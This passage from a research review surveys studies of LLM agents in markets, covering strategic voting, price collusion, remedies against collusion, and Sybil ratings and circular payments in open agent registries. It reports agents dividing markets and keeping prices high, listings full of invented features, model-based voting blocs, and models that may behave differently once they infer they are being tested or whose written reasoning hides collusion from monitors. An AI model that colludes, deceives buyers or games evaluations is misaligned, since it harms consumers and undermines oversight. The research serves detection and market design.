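The money in the simulated markets is also imaginary. This may not affect a language model's behavior much, but real gains and losses would change what principals do. A person whose agent paid $45,000 for a wreck would rewrite its instructions or insist on approving the next purchase. A fraudster who made $40,000 from one sale could buy better software and wait longer for the next sale. Real money would therefore strengthen both buyers and fraudsters, and the simulations can't show which would benefit more.

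Simulations with short histories leave out some of the most profitable frauds. The Lemon Market lasts 50 rounds and its scores cover only ten votes, so votes from ten satisfied customers remove any earlier fraud from a seller's score. No seller has time to build a good reputation over years and then exploit it. Lei and colleagues cite a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. To reproduce this, a simulation would need sellers who have long records and know when they plan to leave.

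### Do language models vote strategically?

Market operators may also use votes, for example to settle a dispute or judge work. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under nearly every voting rule a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to test whether language models would work out when and how to do this.

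Each election has five voters and three to five candidates. The model receives its own true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, then submits a ballot. A program finds the best possible misreport by brute force.

1. It works out who wins if the model votes honestly.
2. It works out who would win under every other ballot the model could submit. With five candidates, there are 120 possible rankings, or 32 possible ballots if voters only mark the candidates they approve of.
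3. It marks each ballot that produces a winner the model likes better, and notes which of these gives the best result.

In the earlier vote between Acme, Brown and Clark, for example, the ninth agent can rank the three suppliers in six ways. Brown wins if the agent submits either of the two rankings with Brown first, and Acme wins if it submits any of the other four. The agent prefers Brown to Acme, so it benefits from lying with either of those two rankings. A voter who filled in the ballot at random would choose one of them a third of the time.

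The benchmark contains 600 elections. The model can gain by misreporting its preferences in only half of them, so the benchmark can also measure how often it does so with nothing to gain. One version of the prompt asks the model to vote honestly, another to get the best result it can, a third to remember that honest voting is important, and a fourth to act as an expert on voting.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues don't report results for any language model, so it is still unknown how often models find a profitable lie in these elections or lie without gaining. They do report results for random ballots, a baseline any model would have to beat. A random ballot is a profitable lie in 22% of the elections where one exists. Where none exists, it differs from the honest ballot 93% of the time, so frequent misreporting by a model in those elections may simply reflect confusion about the rule.

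| Voting rule | How it picks the winner | Random ballots that are profitable lies | Average gain from the best lie, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Most points, with more points for higher places | 12.8% | 1.32 |
| Approval | Most voters approve | 18.7% | 1.10 |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins | 21.7% | 1.25 |
| Plurality | Most first places | 26.9% | 1.32 |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly drops the candidate with fewest first places | 29.9% | 1.32 |

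By this measure, Borda is the hardest rule to exploit and instant runoff the easiest. But Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues warn against treating the random-ballot results as predictions. They cite work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate votes with limited information and found nearly the opposite, with Borda comparatively easy to manipulate and instant runoff comparatively hard. A random ballot can succeed without understanding the rule, whereas a strategist in an instant runoff has to work out who drops out in each round. Language models might behave more like the networks than like random ballots, but this has not been tested.

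The benchmark also can't measure how common profitable lies are, because its designers chose half of the elections to contain one. It tests only one voter with one ballot, so it leaves out the false names and groups that make even two-candidate votes unsafe. Its voters see everyone else's ballot before choosing their own, which few real panels would allow.

#### Honest rules and careless voters

Even rules that reward honesty don't guarantee it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two small Llama models under bidding rules that made honesty the best strategy, 30 times each, with a true value of 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The goods still went to the right bidder in all 60 trials, but a low bid could have lost the item to a closer rival. The test was small, and a bug in the program that read the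 bids at first made Llama 4 Scout look less honest than it was. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that human subjects in laboratories also sometimes misreport their preferences when honesty would serve them best.

Votes can also change for reasons other than strategy. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues found in *LLM Voting* that the votes of two older models, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, depended on the voting method and the order of the options. *Generative AI voting* (2026), which considers AI systems that vote on behalf of absent people, argues that fair voting methods can withstand such biases and inconsistencies. However, a coordinated group is harder to withstand than scattered errors.

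Language-model agents can form voting blocs when they know which model the others run on. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents labelled as GPT, Qwen or Gemma elected a representative over several rounds and could message each other. In some transcripts, GPT agents urged one another to unite behind a GPT candidate, arguing that a Qwen representative would weaken their influence. One switched its vote for this reason. The transcripts don't establish how often such blocs form, and the agents knew their model families only because the prompts named them. An operator could hide this information from a panel of evaluators, though members that run on the same model might still share blind spots.

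## Experiments on rules meant to prevent collusion and fraud

An operator can try to stop collusion or fraud by forbidding it in the agents' instructions or by making it unprofitable. Several experiments from 2026 compare these approaches on the same agents. The researchers mostly tested remedies they had designed themselves, so the reported effect sizes warrant some caution.

### A written ban and an outside enforcer

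*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches in a market that Lin, Ojha, Cai and Chen had used to study market division. Each round, two firms decide how much of products A and B to produce, up to 100 units in total. Each product's price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit of it the firms produce. One firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other's costs are reversed.

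If the firms compete, each produces about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,800 a round, an extra $356 at the buyers' expense.

The researchers grade each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The grade depends on how far the firms specialise and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive outcome. In the competitive outcome, each firm puts about 64% of its output into its cheaper product. The researchers class a run as severe if either firm puts more than about 84% into one product.

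The experiment ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that the firms might be monitored. In the third, an outside institution watched the market and imposed penalties.

The institution follows a governance graph, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them.

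1. A firm starts in good standing. An ordinary program, not a language model, checks for four patterns: firms changing output in step, firms' outputs staying nearly equal, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising.
2. If the patterns cross set thresholds, a second program, the controller, gives the firm a warning, which costs nothing.
3. If they persist, the firm pays a fine of 35% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Repeated violations raise the rate to 75% and then 100%.
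4. If a fined firm still doesn't change, the controller can remove it from the market for several rounds.
5. Two rounds of recovery earn a credit that reduces the penalty, and warnings and suspensions expire with time.

The controller can make only the moves listed in the file, and it logs each one. Every round, each firm also receives a notice of its standing, its penalties and how to recover.

The institution deters collusion if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. With the figures above, a 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, which deters market division if the chance of paying it is at least 56%. For a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough. But the condition covers only one round's extra profit, and firms keep what they earned before the institution caught them. On average, the first warning or fine took effect around round five.

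| | No rules | Written ban | Outside institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The institution lowered the average grade in all six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It needed constant enforcement to do so, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and penalising or warning at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

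The main weakness is that the institution penalises the same patterns that determine the grade. If each firm made 30 units of each product, the price would be $70, the same as when they divide the market, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than under competition. The run would still get a grade of 0. The check for nearly equal outputs might catch these firms, but the grade doesn't show whether they were overcharging. The fall in profits doesn't show this either, because it is partly due to fines.

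The comparison with the written ban is also uneven because the notices told firms every round to diversify across products. Some of the improvement may come from this repeated, specific advice instead of the fines. A condition with notices but no fines would separate the two. The researchers also used pilot runs to choose the institution's settings, keeping those that reduced severe collusion. They collected the final results afterwards, so the tuning doesn't invalidate them, but an operator's first attempt would probably do worse.

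Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) set out the broader framework behind this approach in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They argue that training and prompts can't guarantee that agents will follow rules, so breaking the rules must have consequences imposed from outside the model. Someone still has to write those rules, and their thresholds depend on a calculation of the competitive outcome. That calculation requires the firms' costs, which firms have reason to misreport. Outsiders can use the public log to check whether the controller followed the rules file, but not whether the file is fair, and firms would have an incentive to capture its author.

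### When instructions work

Keppo and colleagues had more success with instructions. When they told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, its prices fell almost to cost. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, the written ban raised the same model's average grade from 2.93 to 3.60, so a difference between models can't explain the conflicting results.

One possible reason is that a seller who sets prices can comply by charging less, while a firm that sets quantities has to recognise that specialising in its cheaper product can divide the market, even though it looks like good management. The written ban also told firms to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit, which may have made it confusing. The ban may still have helped in a way the grades don't measure, since average profit was 4% lower with it. Testing the same wording in both markets would help to separate these explanations.

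*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tests of a small DeepSeek reasoning model in the standard two-seller pricing market. An instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90, further above the Nash price of $1.47, but lowered the sellers' profits. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. Part of the problem may be that "avoid collusion" doesn't specify what price to charge.

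### Penalties that agents can't see

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning in the prompt with two other remedies. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same standard market and received the instruction that had produced the highest prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Each condition had seven runs.

| Remedy | Average price | Nash price | Runs above the Nash price |
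|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning about monitoring | $1.58 | $1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden damages | $1.51 | $1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | $1.33 | $1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The hidden damages lower the profits that the agents see. A program keeps a running total of how much each seller has overcharged. Every period, it multiplies this total by a detection probability, which rises with the market price, and subtracts the result from the seller's profit. Nobody tells the agents about the formula. Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had noticed a regulator, so they probably just learned that high prices were less profitable. In the last 50 periods, the deduction averaged under 5% of profit.

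Garra based this design on Joseph Harrington's model of cartels, in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge reduce that price. A cartel that will pay the same fine for overcharging by $1 or $10 has little reason to stop at $1. Enforcement is easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the regulator knows the Nash and monopoly prices and can deduct damages immediately. An agent that had to pay damages years later might not connect them with its prices.

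The extra seller charged random prices around $1.47. The two agents' average price fell by 40 cents, but adding a third seller lowers the Nash price by only about 9 cents. The rest of the fall may come from the disruption of the agents' pricing. But the remedy requires someone to supply real goods, and it pushed prices below the level at which the two agents were doing the best they could for their owners.

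Seven runs of one model are too few to rank the remedies firmly. Garra also tested Fish and colleagues' other instruction, under which the average price was already $1.40 without the warning. With the warning, it was $1.45. The difference could be chance, but the result provides no evidence that warnings help when agents are already competing.

### Making honesty pay without knowing the truth

A marketplace can record prices but usually can't verify product claims, such as whether a jacket is waterproof. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that write product listings and can invent features to beat their rivals. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the features agents added were false, even when the prompt included an instruction to be honest.

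The marketplace in the simulation receives only complaints, which are unreliable because many misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore set a threshold just above the usual rate of mistaken complaints. Only complaints above it lower the seller's rating, which reduces its sales.

Suppose that 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, 30% of misled buyers complain, and the threshold is 7.5%.

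- An honest seller has a complaint rate of 5% and pays no penalty.
- A seller that misleads half its buyers has a rate of 17.5% (half of 30% plus half of 5%), which is 10 points over the threshold.
- A seller that misleads one buyer in ten has a rate of exactly 7.5%, so it escapes.

The rule can deter large-scale lying only if p_det > p_false(1 + m), where p_det is the share of misled buyers who complain, p_false is the share of satisfied buyers who complain, and m is the margin (0.5 in the example). If only 7% of misled buyers complained, a seller could mislead every buyer without penalty.

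Yang and colleagues assume that buyers question a trusted seller's claims less and so complain less about its lies. To compensate, their rule makes the penalty for each excess complaint 4.6 times as severe at the top rating as at the bottom. But the penalty applies only to complaints above the threshold, so increasing it has no effect on a seller that stays below. If complaints about lies are also 4.6 times less frequent at the top rating, a top-rated liar is penalized only if about 35% of buyers would complain when misled by a bottom-rated seller. The factor of 4.6 is an assumption, and an operator would need audits to estimate the real one.

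In simulated markets with 30 sellers, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. They lost 9% of their sales under a strong flat penalty with no threshold and 4% under each of three established ways of scoring sellers. The rule also protected buyers better than the alternatives, partly because liars with low ratings sold less.

However, the penalty alone barely changed how much the agents lied, even though it had made honesty profitable. They became more honest only when a falling rating also triggered a note in their prompts reminding them to watch their rating and sales and reconsider their recent changes. Once the agents could remember the note, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in two open models, and by 17 and 34 points in two commercial ones. A generic note with the same timing had no effect.

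A marketplace can't edit a seller's prompt, but it could send similar advice when it notifies the seller of a lower rating. An owner who saw sales falling would also have good reason to change the prompt. Making sure that complaints are genuine is harder. In the simulation, no rival filed false complaints and no seller replaced a name that had a bad reputation with a new one, so a real marketplace would still need some control over identities.

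### Changing only the trading rules

An operator can also choose how agents trade. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers values of $100, $90, $70 and $50 for one unit of a good, and four sellers costs of $30, $45, $65 and $85. The best outcome is three trades, which create total gains of $120, and the competitive price is between $65 and $70. Four models each ran ten five-period markets under each of five rules.

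| Trading rule | Share of possible gains achieved | Trades per period | Who got more of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market: a program matches sealed offers | 88.6% | 2.55 | Sellers |
| Continuous double auction: agents arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 2.42 | Sellers |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 1.52 | Buyers (83.7%) |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 1.41 | Sellers (85.7%) |
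| Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | 1.91 | Roughly even |

In Chupilkin's markets, whichever side posted the prices got the smaller share, apparently because it made its offers generous enough to attract a trade. But these markets lasted only five periods and didn't test for collusion. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment also posted prices and kept them high over 300 periods, so letting sellers post prices doesn't always protect buyers.

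The best rule may also depend on which models are trading. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gains in the call market but only 35.2% in the continuous auction, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81.4%. The call market did well on average, but traders must trust its operator with their sealed offers.

### Anti-cartel tools for agents

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes adapting the tools authorities use against human cartels for AI agents. It draws on past cases and other researchers' simulations rather than a new experiment.

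Sanctions could include fines, restrictions on an agent's tools and exclusion from the market. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated collusion among Q-learning programs. A developer can evade exclusion, however, by slightly altering a banned model and entering it as a new one. It can also be hard to show which agent, or which part of its training, caused a collusive result. Penalties on owners would avoid some of these problems, though harsh ones might discourage useful cooperation.

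Leniency programs reward the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel, while other members were fined. This works because members know what they have done and fear that someone else will report it first. Agents that collude tacitly may have no agreement to confess. Agents might also invent accusations against competitors to collect a reward, and a regulator would struggle to verify those accusations.

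Banerjee's version, which Idowu and colleagues describe, guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, without requiring a confession, but pays only if the others retaliate. The first seller has little to fear from retaliation, so the cut is worthwhile, and rivals who know this have less reason to retaliate. In theory, nobody ever has to pay the guarantee, but sellers could take turns staging price cuts to collect it, and the operator would have to distinguish retaliation from ordinary price competition.

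AI agents may be easier to audit than people, because they can leave full logs of their messages and decisions. Investigators could also replay a market with one price changed, as Tran and Yu did. However, agents trained on similar data can behave alike without coordinating. Agents that learn the auditor's thresholds may also adapt to them, so Idowu and colleagues recommend some random audits.

Market design aims to prevent collusion, for example by using sealed bids or delaying information about rivals. After a European Commission investigation, container shipping companies stopped publishing their intended price rises. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding prices and summarising data lowered prices, which supports this approach for agents. The case for mixing models is weaker. Idowu and colleagues cite Keppo and colleagues in its favour, but Lee's most collusive market combined Gemini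 and Claude.

Some of the tools also conflict. Idowu and colleagues suggest changing agents' identifiers to keep the agents from forming stable partnerships, but sanctions and reputation depend on lasting records. An operator could keep a private list linking identifiers to owners, if participants trusted it to do so.

### Certification before market access

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring reasoning agents to pass behavioural tests before they can make market decisions. It argues that the law mostly tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain and courts find it hard to prove. The first reason no longer holds if agents can sustain collusion easily. Collusion between agents is also harder to prove, because neither the owner's prompt nor the agent's reasoning has to mention it.

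In an experiment on the small DeepSeek model, adjusting the model's internal activity while it set prices raised the collusion index from 0.01 to 0.78. A language model that read the written reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32–34% throughout, and seven judges from several model families also failed to track the change. A regulator would therefore have to examine an agent's behavior rather than its written reasoning, using test markets that developers haven't seen and that change often.

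Critics may say that simulated markets exaggerate collusion because they leave out new competitors and uncertain demand. The paper replies that real markets also have features that help collusion, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. This is fair, but it means the simulations could overstate or understate collusion.

Another objection is that certification would hold machines to a stricter standard than human managers, who may lawfully follow a rival's price. The reply is that the law accepts this conduct because it is hard to prevent, not because it is harmless. Critics may also think courts can adapt by relying on economic evidence about prices. The paper answers that high prices often have innocent causes, so penalties based on prices alone would sometimes punish lawful conduct. A certification test could have a similar problem if agents failed it just for charging high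 prices. Regulators could reduce this risk by also testing how an agent responds to a rival's price cut.

A more practical objection is that the same model can behave very differently in different markets. Fish and colleagues changed prices by rewording an instruction, Bichler and colleagues by changing the data, and Lee by changing the rivals. A model might also recognise a test and compete only until it ends. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite evidence that models can adjust their behaviour when they infer that they are being tested. A certificate for the model alone would therefore give little assurance. A more reliable certificate would also cover the firm's instructions and data, require tests of the agent against many kinds of rival, and lapse when the firm made a significant change.

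## Measurements of open agent registries and payment networks

In the fraud experiments above, the researchers always knew which sellers were cheating. Researchers who study live registries and payment networks have to infer this from public records.

### How ERC-8004 records an agent

Each agent's token in the identity registry links to a registration file, which lists the addresses (endpoints) where other software can reach the agent's services. The owner can leave the link empty. Owners can also sell the token, and the buyer gets the agent's ratings too because they are attached to the token.

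A client rates an agent by sending the reputation registry a number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸ and up to two labels of the client's choice, such as "uptime" or "quality". The client can link to evidence, such as proof of payment, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. The registry blocks ratings from an agent's registered owner and operators, but they can get around this by using a new wallet.

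The registry can average ratings from any set of reviewers the reader chooses. According to the standard, averaging everyone's ratings makes the result vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

### Registered agents and working agents

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026. The standard's validation registry had no confirmed deployment on any of them.

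| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

About 12,000 of the 173,473 agents (7%) had a valid file that listed a service. The number of usable agents could be lower, because some of the listed endpoints may not work. It could also be higher, because the researchers counted a file as valid only if one field matched the standard exactly. On Base, 25% of agents had a readable file that failed this test.

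Many registrations came from scripts. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 48% of all agents, and the top 1% of wallets hold 58.5% of agents. The files of 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC, contain minor variations of the same description of a trading agent. But a large holder isn't necessarily one party posing as many separate parties. On Base, for example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 tokens and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses.

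Later counts are higher. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August, and Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, cite more than 550,000 by October. But the counts are not fully consistent. Jin and colleagues found 40,591 agents on Base, about 10,000 fewer than Xiong and colleagues had found there in May. The gap may exist because Jin and colleagues took totals from a public registry interface instead of reading the blockchain's own records.

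### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's average rating must meet before a stranger can rely on it, and find that ERC-8004's ratings meet none of them.

Averaging ratings makes sense only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. Some reviewers on Ethereum use the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others use it for scores out of 100, so an agent with a 4 and an 86 gets a meaningless average of 45. On Base, 730 of the "ratings" above 100 are revenue amounts.

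A few hostile reviewers must not be able to move an agent's score at will. An attacker can move the average of n ratings from m to a target t by adding one rating of (n + 1)t − nm. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Setting a minimum rating and a maximum of 100 would prevent this but wouldn't stop inflation. An agent with five ratings that average 80 needs five more ratings of 100 to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that one extra rating of 100 would lift the median agent to 90. Using the median rating instead of the average would limit the effect of extreme ratings, but would offer little protection to an agent with only two or three.

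Ratings are reliable only if they come from real interactions. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers also checked payments on Base and found that only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses.

Finally, manipulating a score must cost more than the manipulator can gain. The median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. These costs are low because one rating is usually enough and the only expense is the network fee. Among agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median income was $0.70, 259 times the median cost of manipulation there. This doesn't show that manipulation is profitable, because income isn't profit. A false score also earns nothing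 unless buyers use it to choose an agent, and the study didn't measure whether they do.

The second condition is a harsh test because the standard's documentation warns against averaging everyone's ratings. But according to Xiong and colleagues, the reviewer-scoring services that the standard relies on don't exist yet. Filtering by label also doesn't help when reviewers use the same label for different scales.

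### Who wrote the ratings

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers under common control by tracing how their wallets were first funded. A new wallet needs a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay its first network fee. The researchers identified the wallet that first sent this currency to each reviewer, then the wallet that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same source, including across blockchains.

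| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on agents that kept some others | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

A shared source of funds is weak evidence that wallets have the same owner, because strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange also share a source. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as sources, but do not mention excluding exchanges. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a study of x402, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did keep exchanges from linking unrelated wallets. They argue that common funding alone never establishes single control,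 since a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may legitimately fund them all from one account.

The method can also miss false identities. Someone who funds each wallet from a different exchange would leave no common source to trace, and the method misses some groups because it excludes smart contracts. On Base, the researchers separately found an operator who had funded 80 reviewers through a contract. Each reviewer gave scores of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 wallets then made no further transactions.

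The reviewers' behaviour is better evidence of coordination than their funding. On BSC, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total there, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. These ratings are almost certainly automated, but a score of 70 is an odd way to promote an agent, and flagged ratings on BSC tended to lower agents' scores. Some of these reviewers may belong to testing services or to developers trying out the registry. The flagged ratings on Ethereum look more like deliberate promotion. They raised agents' scores and reached 81% of the rated agents that listed a service, but only 9% of those with no registration file.

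The 90.6% figure for Base is best read as the share of reviewers with a common source of funds, not as a rate of fraud. The finding that the ratings lack evidence is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the flags.

### Payments are also easy to fake

Xiong and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 require every rating to point to a real payment or task. The registry would have to check the proof, because flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the Base ratings that claim a payment and the same share of those that don't. It would also have to check that the payer and the agent are different parties.

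Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. An intermediary usually pays the network fee, so it costs users almost nothing to send money between their own wallets. The researchers sorted the payments by how far the money went.

- In 21.2% of payments, the payer and the recipient were the same wallet, or the money circulated in a group of wallets without ever leaving it.
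- Another 63.8% stayed within a group of wallets linked by funding or by improbably similar addresses, though some money later left the group.
- The remaining 15% reached someone outside any group that the researchers could identify.

In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the $415,765 it received to the wallet that had funded the group. Ling and colleagues don't call this fraud, because a company might record its customers' real purchases this way, but such payments can't count as independent demand. Across all the payments they studied, they estimate that between $187,861 and $20.3 million was independent. The lower figure is the money that reached sellers in a public catalogue from outside any known group, and the higher one is everything they couldn't show to be circular.

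Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million payments on Base over 30 days, worth a total of $639,049, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They describe this as a broad base of sellers, but the number of recipient addresses does not reliably indicate the number of working businesses. Ling and colleagues traced 25,163 services in the public catalogue to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

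### Turning payments into a rating

Anyone can fake the number of payments a provider receives, so Ramji and colleagues built Anduin to rate a provider by its links to providers that the buyer already pays. Anduin follows the flow-based approach, in which false identities can't raise a score without real dealings with honest parties. The data cover 157 days of x402 payments on 16 blockchains, from March to August 2026, with a median payment of one cent.

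Suppose Ann's agent has paid a data service $4 and is looking for a translator. Bob has paid $8 each to the data service and a translator, and Cara has paid each of them $1. Under plain maximum flow, the translator scores 4, because all the trust has to pass through Ann's $4. The version of Anduin that Ramji and colleagues prefer counts Ann's $4 once for each of the two buyers who connect her to the translator, which makes $8 available. Bob's payments can carry all $8, so the translator scores 8. This change makes the scores more useful, because plain maximum flow left 78% of buyers with tied candidates.

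A dishonest translator could invent Bob and Cara as customers. Their payments to the translator would cost it only network fees, because the money stays with the same owner, but it would lose the money they pay to the data service. Ramji and colleagues prove that, however many false customers the translator invents, its score can't exceed the total those customers pay to providers Ann already uses.

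To test the ratings, Ramji and colleagues used 90 days of payments to predict which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay next, from an average of 381 candidates. Anduin ranked the right provider first for up to 23.6% of buyers under the main ways of weighting payments, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. A variant that counts the days on which a buyer paid each provider reached 25.5%, but they left it out of their main attack tests because faking the count takes time as well as money. The table uses a slightly less accurate version, for which they calculated the cost of an attack.

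| Rating rule | Right provider ranked first | Cost of reaching first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of reaching the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Anduin, preferred version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Anduin is about as accurate as simply counting shared customers, but faking a first-place ranking costs 23 times as much under Anduin. Faking a top-ten ranking costs only about a third more.

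The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days, so a faker who captured more than that share could still profit. Targeting one rich buyer is much cheaper. The biggest spender had spent $12,612, and first place in that buyer's ranking costs $291.

The rating also treats every payment as a recommendation. In about half of the buyer-provider pairs, the buyer had paid only once, and the rating doesn't distinguish those who got gibberish from those who were happy. The security proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the dishonest provider, so it doesn't cover a provider that does good work first and cheats later. It also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers that the buyer already uses.

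The test has a similar weakness, because it measures whether Anduin predicts buyers' choices, not whether those choices were good. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but not payments between different wallets with the same owner. If such payments are as common as Ling and colleagues found, some of the predicted choices may be operators moving money between their own wallets. The 813 buyers are also unusual, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period paid anyone in the following 30 days. A newcomer with no payment history also gets no ratings.

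### Limiting the loss instead

AgentValve, by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much buyers can lose when a rating is wrong. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust, in dollars, to some of the others. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, and it ties up that trust until the buyer reports on the result. A good or neutral report frees the trust for later payments, and a bad one removes it permanently.

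Suppose honest participants have extended $10 of trust to a fraudster through each of two links. The fraudster can create thousands of identities that trust one another with millions of dollars, but all payments from honest buyers must pass through those two links, so at most $20 is at risk at any time. Under plain flow-based scores, Mal could collect a dollar of credit through each of fifty false identities. AgentValve prevents this because the first payment uses up the trust that the others would need.

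A dishonest buyer could use false complaints to destroy trust between honest participants, but only after paying honest sellers and giving them good reports. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage is at most the amount paid to honest sellers multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links in a chain. If chains can have four links, a buyer who has paid honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $300 of trust.

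In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. The tests used a network built from Ethereum transactions and simulated payments, so they check the mathematics and software but not how a live market would respond. The protection also depends on buyers noticing bad work, because when a buyer's agent approves gibberish, the same trust becomes available for another fraud.

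Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable for a $50 job but several times the median x402 payment. The network also needs a set of honest participants to start from, and new sellers pay one of them a fee to join. Whoever chooses these first participants gains some control over who can trade.

### Stakes, personhood and legal identity

A market can make false identities expensive or check who is behind them. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per owner rather than per wallet, and suggest that reviewers post a stake, which they lose if a dispute goes against them. Each remedy burdens honest participants in a different way.

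| Remedy | Privacy | Openness | Who is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Needs no name | Anyone with money can join | People who can't afford to lock money up |
| Proof of a unique human | Needs a document or body scan at enrolment, though later use can be anonymous | Depends on an approved issuer | People without documents, or who refuse a scan |
| Tie to a legal entity | Reveals the owner to the issuer, and often to the public | Depends on company registers and whoever checks them | Hobbyists, and people in places where registering a company is slow or expensive |

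A stake costs a cheat less than its face value if the cheat can withdraw it later. If every reviewer must deposit $5, a cheat needs $5,000 to create a thousand false reviewers. But a cheat who withdraws the money undetected after a month loses only about $21 in interest, at an annual rate of 5%. The stake deters cheating only if somebody investigates, and Ramji and colleagues note that an evaluator's minimum fee, for example $1, is far larger than a typical one-cent payment. A $5 deposit is also seven times what the median paid agent on Base had earned, so it might keep out more honest beginners than cheats.

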